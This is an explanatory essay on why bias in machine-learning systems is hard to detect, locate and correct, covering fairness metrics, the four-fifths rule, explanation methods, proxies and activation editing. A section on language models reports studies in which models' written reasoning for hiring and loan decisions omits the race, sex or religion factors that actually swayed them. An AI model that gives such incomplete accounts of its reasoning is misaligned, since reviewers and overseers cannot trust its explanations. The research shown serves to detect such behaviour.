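# Why technical complexity makes bias in machine-learning systems hard to locate and correct

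## What is bias in a machine-learning system, and where can it enter?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from recorded examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Lenders, insurers, employers and courts use such rules to estimate outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will offend again. The estimates can affect different groups unequally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists cases from several countries, including a Dutch fraud-detection system that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities who received childcare benefits, and an Austrian employment service's algorithm that gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people. Group membership is sometimes one of the inputs, but the difference often appears without it.

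### How a rule comes out of examples

Suppose an employer hiring for a call centre wants software to do the first sift of applications. The employer starts with records on past staff. Each person's record contains *features*, the input variables the software will use to make its prediction. Here they are years of experience, the result of a typing test and the number of gaps in the work history. Each record also contains a *label*, the outcome the software should learn to predict. In this case, the label is whether the person was still in the job, with a satisfactory rating, after a year.

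A *model* is a formula that turns features into a score. In a very simple model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, converted to a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an applicant will prove suitable. Training is the search for the weights. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores every past employee and compares each score with that person's label. It then shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the total error, and repeats this many times. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines the goal as finding a function f that makes the average of J(f(x), y) as small as possible, where x is a person's features, y is the label, and J is a penalty for wrong predictions. The expression doesn't refer to groups, and an error on one person counts as much as the same error on another,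 so a group with many members in the records influences the weights more than a group with few.

The employer turns the model's scores into decisions by picking a threshold, for example 0.5, then inviting everyone above it to interview and rejecting the rest. A threshold of 0.6 would reject more people, perhaps in different proportions from each group, even though the model would be the same.

Now suppose that past employees with long gaps in their work history tended to leave early. The weight on gaps comes out negative, so applicants with gaps lose points. If more women than men have such gaps, more women lose points, and the gaps have become a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about sex. Nobody at the firm wrote that rule or even considered it. People chose the features, the label, the type of formula, the penalty and the threshold, but nobody chose the weights. This model has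 three weights, while a large modern model has millions or billions. Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screening tools can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can properly explain.

### Why there is usually no faulty line to find

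By contrast, suppose a programmer had written a rule to reject anyone with a gap of more than a year. If a rejected applicant complained, an engineer could rerun the application, step through the program and find the rule. Deleting it would remove the effect.

An engineer who steps through the trained model finds multiplications and additions, all of them correct. The same lines of code would run in a model that produced no difference between men and women; only the numbers would differ, and each number depends on the records of all the past employees at once. (Ordinary faults can be elusive too, and now and then a skewed result does come from a plain programming slip. The contrast is about the usual case.)

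It is also unclear what a failure would look like. A crash shows up in a single run, but as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) points out, unfair treatment of an individual cannot show up in a single input, because it is defined by comparing that person with a similar one who may differ only in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Differences between whole groups show up only across many cases. Either way, the engineer has no single failing case to replay. Software engineers still speak of "fairness bugs", which *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) defines as imperfections that create a gap between the actual and the required fairness conditions. That definition is usable once somebody has stated the required condition, which nobody had done at the call centre.

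### Disparity, bias and what to do about them

The field's vocabulary is confused. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology". Abeba Birhane, in her entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes the term as shorthand for many different problems. She also reports that critics object to the word "bias" because they think it is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident. Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error in an estimate, whether or not it involves groups of people.

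A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. *Bias* is a systematic disparity that somebody has judged to be unjustified, and measurement alone cannot settle that judgement. For example, if one group types faster on average, a call centre's typing test will produce a disparity. The employer may be able to defend it if staff type all day, but it is harder to defend if they hardly type at all.

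Detecting a disparity, locating its cause and correcting it are likewise three separate jobs that need different evidence. Baumann's thesis similarly divides the work into measuring, decomposing and fixing. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a bias-checking tool that runs inside a programmer's code editor, uses "fairness debugging" to mean detecting, quantifying, localizing and explaining bias so that a developer can act on it.

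Detecting a bias does not guarantee that someone can locate its source or correct it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. He had detected the disparity correctly, but his model, unlike the smile detector, already had plenty of examples. The human ratings were skewed, and more ratings from the same source repeated the skew.

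### Measuring a disparity

Suppose the call centre receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. The employer rejects the applicants the model flags as unsuitable and interviews the rest. The figures below are invented, and they assume we know how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, which no real employer knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, invited (correct) | 720 | 440 |
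| Unsuitable, invited (wrong) | 80 | 160 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (correct) | 120 | 240 |
| Suitable, rejected (wrong) | 80 | 160 |
| **All applicants** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. For group A it is (720 + 80) / 1,000, or 80%, and for group B it is (440 + 160) / 1,000, or 60%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 60 / 80, or 0.75.

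Neither number accounts for which applicants were suitable. The *false positive rate* does, because it is the share of people the model flags among those it should not flag. ("Positive" here means flagged, which in this example means rejected.) Group A has 800 suitable applicants, of whom the employer rejects 80, or 10%. Group B has 600, of whom the employer rejects 160, or about 27%. A suitable applicant from group B is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to lose the interview by mistake. A well-known accusation of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. In a 2016 investigation that Baumann cites, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

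The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged. It is 40% for both groups (80 out of 200 in group A and 160 out of 400 in group B). An employer who looked only at this measure would correctly conclude that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but a suitable applicant from group B would also be right to complain about the false positive rate. The two measures lead to different conclusions because 20% of applicants in group A are unsuitable, compared with 40% in group B. When these shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every measure at once.

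Overall accuracy would have hidden all of this. The model is right about 1,520 of the 2,000 applicants, or 76%, but its accuracy is 84% for group A and 68% for group B. Ferrara (2026) makes the general point with an example from credit in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*: a scoring model can maximise a lender's profit and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data reflects past discrimination in lending. Every figure in the table except the selection rates and the impact ratio also depends on the label. If supervisors rated members of group B too harshly, some of the 240 "correct" rejections were mistakes as well.

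### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and are part of the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), give American employment regulators a rule of thumb for the impact ratio. When the selection rate of a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the enforcement agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold.

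An impact ratio below 0.8 is only a reason for scrutiny. Under the guidelines, the employer can still justify the procedure by validating it, which means producing evidence that it measures or predicts what the job requires. Deciding whether the procedure is justified is the legal version of the step from disparity to bias. US lawyers call unjustified harm from a practice that is neutral on its face *disparate impact*, and distinguish it from *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of the protected attribute.

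The guidelines allow for exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With ten applicants in each group, eight invitations for group A and six for group B also give a ratio of 0.75, and one more invitation for group B raises it to 0.875. Ferrara argues that fixed cut-offs raise false alarms about small groups, especially those that combine several attributes such as race, sex and age, and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If an employer invites 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, well above the cut-off, but the second group's rejection rate is double the first's.

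The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Disparate-impact liability would remain because it is in the statute. A separate proposal matters more for detection because it would end the duty to keep the records by race, sex and ethnicity needed to calculate an impact ratio.

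Under the opinion, as the Justice Department summarises it, people who bring a disparate-impact claim must show that the specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and must identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less unequal results. On that reading, a rejected applicant who can show a low ratio must also locate its cause and propose a correction.

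### Where bias can enter

A *pipeline* is the chain of data steps, models, rules and people that produces a final decision. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six points in it where harm to a group can arise.

- The world recorded in the data: *historical bias* arises when the data are accurate but describe a state of affairs that a model ought not to carry forward, as when an image search for "CEO" returns almost only men because few chief executives are women.
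- Sampling: *representation bias* arises when the data contain too few examples of some group, as when researchers collect them through a smartphone app and miss older and poorer people.
- Measurement: *measurement bias* arises when a feature or label stands in for the thing of interest less faithfully for one group than for another, as arrests do for crime where the police patrol some communities more heavily.
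- Model building: *aggregation bias* arises when a single model serves groups for whom the same feature means different things, as with a blood test for diabetes whose typical values differ by ethnicity and sex.
- Evaluation: *evaluation bias* arises when the test data or the chosen measure of success conceal poor performance on a group, as with two collections of face images in which dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4%.
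- Use: *deployment bias* arises when people use a system for something other than its intended task, as when judges use a score for the risk of future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

Birhane's entry cites another way to classify bias, proposed by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996, with three categories: bias that already exists in society, bias from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. The finer list above is more useful for repairs because each remedy acts on a particular step. Collecting more data changes the sampling but not the measurement, which is why it did not help the engineer with the hiring model. Even perfect sampling may not be enough, since a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of a representative sample, and that may be too little to learn from.

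The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these biases at once. Suresh and Guttag think that a shortage of training pictures probably caused the face-image errors on dark-skinned women, while the unbalanced test collections let those errors go unnoticed. Working backwards from the result to the step that caused it is much harder. The call centre's impact ratio of 0.75 could come from thin records on group B or from supervisors who marked its members down, and either cause could produce the same counts in the table.

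## Why can't engineers find the bias by looking inside the model?

An engineer who inspects the call centre's model often can't determine whether thin records or harsh supervisors caused the disparity, because the model is opaque. A system is *opaque* when the people who need to know the reasons for its decisions have no way to find them out.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or government hides how a system works. The second arises when the workings are public but written in code that most people never learned to read. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics a model learns and the way people reason. Training sets all of the model's numbers together, and people don't reason that way, so even the skilled engineers who built the model may see every number and still be unable to say why a case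 came out as it did. Disclosure deals with secrecy, at least in principle, and expert help deals with unfamiliar code, but neither does much about the mismatch.

One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network that read handwritten digits well. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's intermediate steps did not correspond to any such part of a digit.

### What a single weight means

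A lender's scoring formula might use ten features, such as age, savings, housing and the purpose of the loan. If it deducts 15 points for renting, every renter loses 15 points, whatever else is in the application. An engineer can see why an applicant was refused by adding up ten numbers. If she suspects that one feature is a proxy for sex, she can count how many men and women lose points on it. A readable formula can still be a bad one, and the explainable model that Amsterdam chose to screen welfare applications failed.

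A neural network puts intermediate steps, called units, between the features and the score. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. Suppose the call centre's network has just two units, and its features are the length of an applicant's career gap in years and a typing mark out of 10:

- unit 1 = max(0, 2 × gap − typing)
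- unit 2 = max(0, gap + typing − 8)
- score = 10 − 3 × unit 1 + unit 2

The effect of the weight of 2 on gaps in unit 1 depends on the applicant's typing mark and on the other weights. For a slow typist with a mark of 2, lengthening the gap from one year to two raises unit 1 from 0 to 2, and the score falls from 10 to 4. For a fast typist with a mark of 8, unit 1 stays at zero either way, so the weight has no effect, and the score rises from 11 to 12 through unit 2. If the −3 in the last line were +3, the same weight of 2 would make long gaps raise slow typists' scores.

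Even the size of the weight is arbitrary. If we double both weights in unit 1, making it 4 × gap − 2 × typing, and halve the −3 to −1.5, every applicant gets the same score as before.

An engineer can work all this out on paper for a network with two units. A large network can have thousands of units in each of dozens of layers, and most units take their inputs from other units rather than directly from the application. Information about an applicant's sex can be spread across thousands of units in a pattern, rather than held in any single unit, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns.

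### Dividing the credit among the features

Because the weights are hard to read, many engineers use *post hoc* explanation methods, which analyse a finished model's behaviour. A popular kind assigns each feature a share of the credit for a particular score. The shares are often Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants. It then reveals one applicant's features in turn and records how far each one moves the expected score. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. With two features, gap and sex, there are two orders, so:

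credit for gap = ½ × [v(gap) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(gap and sex) − v(sex)]

Here v is the expected score when only the features in brackets are known. To work out v(sex), the method must average over possible values of the unknown gap, which it can draw from all applicants or only from applicants of the same sex.

Suppose there are 50 women and 50 men, and 45 of the women and 5 of the men have a career gap. (The overlap is exaggerated to keep the arithmetic short.) The model starts at 70 points and deducts 20 for a gap, so the average score is 60. A woman with a gap scores 50, which is 10 points below average. If the method fills in her career-gap value from all applicants, knowing her sex doesn't change the expected score, so v(sex) is 60 and the method attributes all 10 points to the gap. If it fills in the value from women only, 90% of whom have gaps, v(sex) is 52. The gap's share is then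 ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (50 − 52), or −6, and the method attributes the remaining −4 to sex, which the model never uses.

Two other scoring rules make the picture worse:

| Rule, starting from 70 points | Credit when filling in from all applicants | Credit when filling in from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 20 for a gap | gap −10, sex 0 | gap −6, sex −4 |
| Deduct 10 for a gap and 10 for being a woman | gap −5, sex −5 | gap −5, sex −5 |
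| Deduct 20 for being a woman | gap 0, sex −10 | gap −4, sex −6 |

All three rules give identical scores to 90 of the 100 applicants, the women with gaps and the men without. Yet the share of the blame assigned to sex ranges from none to all. Neither way of filling in values is a mistake. Drawing from all applicants shows what the formula does with its inputs, but it tests the formula on combinations that rarely occur in real life. Drawing from similar applicants also takes into account how the features are related. An engineer who wants to know whether the model "used sex" has to decide whether she is asking about the formula alone or also about those relationships.

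If a proxy overlaps perfectly with a protected attribute, a rule that uses the proxy and a rule that uses the attribute reach the same decision on every real applicant. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves a general version of this. Whenever the protected attribute can be inferred from a proxy, there are two possible models that agree on every real person, even though only one of them depends on the protected attribute.

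Their example comes from a German credit dataset. A model rates Yahya, a male applicant, as a good risk, and five facts about him are enough to guarantee that rating. His sex is not one of the five, but two of them are that he is single and wants the loan for a car. The dataset contains no single woman who wants a car loan, so the explanation looks neutral but fits only men. Spotting this requires knowledge of the applicants, which the model's formula does not contain.

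The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that post hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair from its inputs and outputs alone. A developer can also produce explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. Alikhademi and Drobina (2021) discuss this danger, called "fairwashing", in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*

### Do explanations help people notice bias?

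An imperfect explanation might still help a careful person find the bias. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image models they had trained to rely on a shortcut, such as a printed tag unrelated to the task. They showed 200 people a model that identifies dog breeds and asked whether they would recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a model themselves. The participants were in two groups, only one of which knew about possible shortcuts.

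Among participants who did not know about the shortcut, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations therefore raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among those who did know, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how heavily a model relies on a concept the user names in advance, so it is little help to someone who doesn't know which concept to name. In tests on X-rays, heat maps of "important" pixels also gave false alarms, highlighting a hospital tag even when the model was not relying on it.

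*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective after all. That would suggest the explanations contain useful information, but it would not show that people can use it.

Dog breeds also have little to do with discrimination. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) describes a more relevant experiment, in which 350 people judged loan applicants. The researchers trained models to be biased against women, either directly, through a feature for gender, or through a proxy, the applicant's university, since some of the universities were women's colleges. In each round, participants saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, which favoured 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and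 then predicted for themselves who would repay on time. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

The charts helped people notice the unfairness when they showed gender, but not when the bias was based on attendance at a women's college. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped participants rationalise the predictions. Some participants remarked that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", which fits that explanation.

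The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some participants which colleges were associated with women. Participants who had the charts now accepted more women, and in the proxy case the impact ratio improved. One participant was unmoved, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". But participants who had both charts and warnings did not make significantly different decisions from people who had neither, so the warnings seem mainly to have undone harm that the charts had caused.

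Another experiment suggests that people can suspect an AI of bias without correcting its errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words related to the job, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* Those overrides were no more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that when the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes.

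The most hopeful result comes from Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole. Participants' average gap between denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 19 with AI advice, and 14 with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The gap between male and female candidates also shrank.

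But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and the researchers counted a gap in either direction as bias. With so few decisions, large gaps can arise by chance. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly the reported figures for race. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the number of questions would not matter, which is hard to accept given the coin-toss figures. The charts also came from a random-number generator instead of a real model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such charts help.

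People may not read the explanations they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the data contradicted its researchers' assumption that participants would look at every explanation in detail.

### What a language model's written reasoning leaves out

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before giving a decision. An employer could read this text to learn why a model rejected an applicant, without looking inside the model, but only if the text includes the factors that led to the rejection.

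Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring. They gave models the same CV twice, changing only the name and pronouns to signal race and sex. In one setting, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black candidates than for white ones, and for female candidates than for male ones. The decision differed between the two versions for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged race or sex in those cases.

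In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on identical qualifications. Both explanations mentioned a military background and a CV that needed polish. The model treated these as minor concerns next to twenty years of experience when it assessed Williams, but as grounds for rejecting Baker. A reviewer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

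*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such factors. One language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests what might sway a decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with the suggested factor and one with it removed or reversed, and submits both to the model under test. The method flags a factor if the decisions that differ between the two versions lean significantly in one direction and the written reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of them.

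Researchers tested seven models, all released in 2025, on hiring, loan and university admission tasks. In hiring, five models were influenced by sex and five by race without mentioning it. These effects favoured women and candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's religion changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

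The amount left out varies by model. For one race-related factor, 67.5% of ordinary responses from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the subject, compared with 6% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of Grok's responses mentioned it only to call it irrelevant, which does not prove that it was.

When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, the method detected 85% of the planted preferences. However, it can only test factors that the suggesting model proposes, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift, justified or not. A lender might try to defend using some of the factors they flag, such as proficiency in English.

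### Removing race and sex from the activations

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention race, the information must still be somewhere in the network. In the most encouraging work, researchers look for it in the *activations*, the numbers that units pass to one another while the model processes a text. Although no single activation stands for race, researchers have found that language models often represent a concept as a direction, a particular combination of many activations that rise and fall together.

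Karvonen and Marks located such directions in four models whose internals are public. They ran each model on invented texts about people whom the text marked as Black or white, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, gave the direction for race. They repeated this for sex. Then, whenever the model processed a CV, they edited its activations:

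v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the full list of activations at one layer, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about Black candidates average 6 along the direction and texts about white candidates average 2, the edit sets every text to 4. It doesn't change the part of v at right angles to u. The edit applies at every layer and to every word or word fragment.

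In simple tests with instructions not to discriminate, all four models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Larger gaps appeared when the tests included realistic detail, such as Meta's description of its company culture, even with the same instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. After the edit, gaps across the models and settings were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

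The edit also worked when a CV had no name or pronoun and the only clue to race was affiliation with a college, either a historically Black one such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Deleting names would not have corrected the bias in these cases. The researchers had derived the directions from entirely different texts, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of particular names.

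The researchers changed a specific part of the model's computation and the disparity nearly vanished, which is much stronger evidence than anything from the explanation experiments. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) that removed only about half of the bias in two smaller models and generalized poorly to differently worded prompts.

As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In one realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase here. Closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would lift the overall rate by only 6 points. An employer who made this edit would have a more even-handed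 but noticeably less selective model, and would need to check whether the extra candidates were any good.

The method has larger limitations. The study covered only Black and white, male and female, and a direction for race does not help with age or disability. Engineers have to know which attribute to look for and have texts that mark it. They also need access to the model's activations, which a firm that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. Karvonen and Marks measured disparities in such models but could not edit them. And because the test compares otherwise identical CVs, it cannot detect a proxy such as the call centre's career gaps, which lower women's scores as a group even if the name on the CV makes no difference.

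Finding the direction also does not explain why the model tied race to the decision. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text was responsible. They deleted it and reran the test on three commercial models, but gaps of similar size remained.

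## Why does deleting race or sex from the data not remove the bias?

An employer who suspects that a model relies on sex as a feature can delete that column from the records and retrain it. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*. It usually fails to remove the bias because other features carry much of the same information, and the retrained model relies more on those features.

In the earlier example, 45 of the 50 women and 5 of the 50 men have a career gap. Suppose everyone works equally well, but supervisors rated every man 70 and every woman 60. A model trained on sex and career gaps would learn to deduct 10 points for being a woman and nothing for a gap. Without the sex column, it would predict the average rating of everyone with a gap (45 women at 60 and 5 men at 70), which is 61, for each person with a gap. For a person without a gap, it would predict 69. The model now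 deducts 8 points for a gap, although gaps had no effect on the work or on the supervisors' ratings. The predictions average 61.8 for women and 68.2 for men, so nearly two-thirds of the original difference remains. The five men with gaps now lose points as well.

Deleting race or sex from the data can leave the same information spread over many other features that each reveal little, which is called *redundant encoding*. For example, a majority vote among 101 features that each predict a person's sex correctly 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time if the features were independent. Real features overlap, so each adds less, but a large dataset may have thousands. Redundant encoding can occur even in records with nothing overtly demographic in them, such as scores on the computer games that the hiring firm pymetrics gave applicants, or clinical numbers that one AI agent passes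 to another.

A model can use proxies for race or sex without anyone intending it to. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this follows from the way AI systems work, because if a protected attribute helps to predict the outcome but is unavailable to the system, training will favour proxies for it.

### Proxies made of one feature, and of several

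*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses in which a feature can be a proxy. *Proxy capacity* is how well someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from the feature, and *proxy use* is whether the feature changes the model's output to a protected group's disadvantage. Photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, for example, but a model trained on them doesn't necessarily use it.

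Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies from complex ones. A *simple proxy* is a single feature, such as "husband" as a proxy for being male. A *complex proxy* is a set of features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Their example is a boys' school that later began to admit girls. Attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone reveals little either. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. In the German credit data, being single and applying for a car loan form another complex proxy, because all the applicants with both features are men.

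An engineer can test whether a model uses a simple proxy by changing that feature and rerunning the case. With a complex proxy, she may not know what to change. To test whether the model uses skin colour in a photograph, she would need a second photograph that differed only in skin colour.

It is easier to check whether the remaining features can reveal sex, by training a second model to predict sex from all of them. If it succeeds, the features jointly reveal sex. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model for this check as for the real decisions, since a simpler one could miss combinations that the real one can detect. Success wouldn't show which features are responsible, or whether the deployed model uses them. Searching every combination of features and subgroups would also turn up some that look revealing only by chance.

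### Why an average correlation can mislead

Lenders in the United States have screened for proxies for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this screening. Lenders typically review the features one by one, looking for any that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", and many keep red, yellow and green lists of what a model may use.

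A correlation is an average over everyone, so it can miss a feature that reveals race or sex for only some people. Weerts and colleagues found an example in Adult, a public dataset of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census, which records each person's relationship to the head of the household. This feature's mutual information with sex, a measure that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), is only 0.271. Yet all but one of the 19,716 husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. The average is low because values such as "not in family" reveal much less about a person's sex.

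Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, constructed a more extreme case with artificial data in which a protected group makes up 20% of the population. In one narrow band near the middle of a feature's range, about 83% of people belong to the group, while everywhere else only 13% do. The correlation between the feature and group membership is only 0.02, because correlation measures a steady rise or fall and the feature's average value is almost the same for members and non-members. Many machine-learning models can still single out such a band and treat the people in it differently. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

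### A test for revealing values

Sharma's test therefore uses the most revealing part of a feature. The engineer divides the feature into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, or single categories like "wife". She calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold.

The threshold has to depend on the size of the group. A region in which 37% of people belong to a group is unremarkable if the group is half the population, but very revealing if it is 3%. Sharma fixes the strength of the evidence instead, using a *Bayes factor*, B, which is how many times more likely a member of the group is than a non-member to fall in the region. If the group's share of the population is π, the threshold is:

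T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

If B is 19 and a group is half the population, the odds of membership rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. For a group that is 3% of the population, they rise from 3:97 to 57:97, or about 37%. The last column shows what would happen if the engineer required a 95% probability of membership for every group.

| Group's share of the population | Threshold when B is 19 | Bayes factor that a flat 95% rule would require |
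|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

A flat rule would thus make it hardest to find proxies for the smallest groups.

On the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" and "wife", as expected. It also flagged work as a private household servant, a category with only 242 people, 94% of them women. That category's correlation with being female is just 0.09, so a screen for high correlations would probably have missed it.

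The test's result depends on the lender's choices. In the career-gap example, 90% of the people with gaps are women, which gives a Bayes factor of 9. The test would flag gaps if the lender set the threshold B at 3, but not at 19. The size of the regions also matters, because a region containing one person is always either 0% or 100% female. Lenders often have no record of race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates make the link between a feature and race look weaker, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. That correction fails for a feature that was used to make the estimate, such as a postcode.

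The test covers only simple proxies, which is its largest gap. Several features can together reveal a person's group even when each one stays below the threshold, and redundant encoding consists of such features.

### Signals that people cannot see

A reviewer can understand why "wife" reveals sex, but in medical images, models have found signals that specialists can't see. Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, and on chest X-rays the models reached an *AUC* between 0.91 and 0.99. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

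The researchers then looked for what the models were using to recognise race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Models could still recognise race after filtering had removed every visible trace of anatomy, and in most cases one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. No radiologist could have put this feature on a list of variables to exclude or cut it out of the image.

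Researchers have since disputed where the signal comes from. *RadDiff* (2026) compared chest X-rays that a model confidently classed as coming from white or Asian patients, and found differences in the placement of tubes and other devices, which reflect hospital practice more than biology. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race, and that any success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between the groups. Such differences would help explain the signal, but it would still be a proxy for race.

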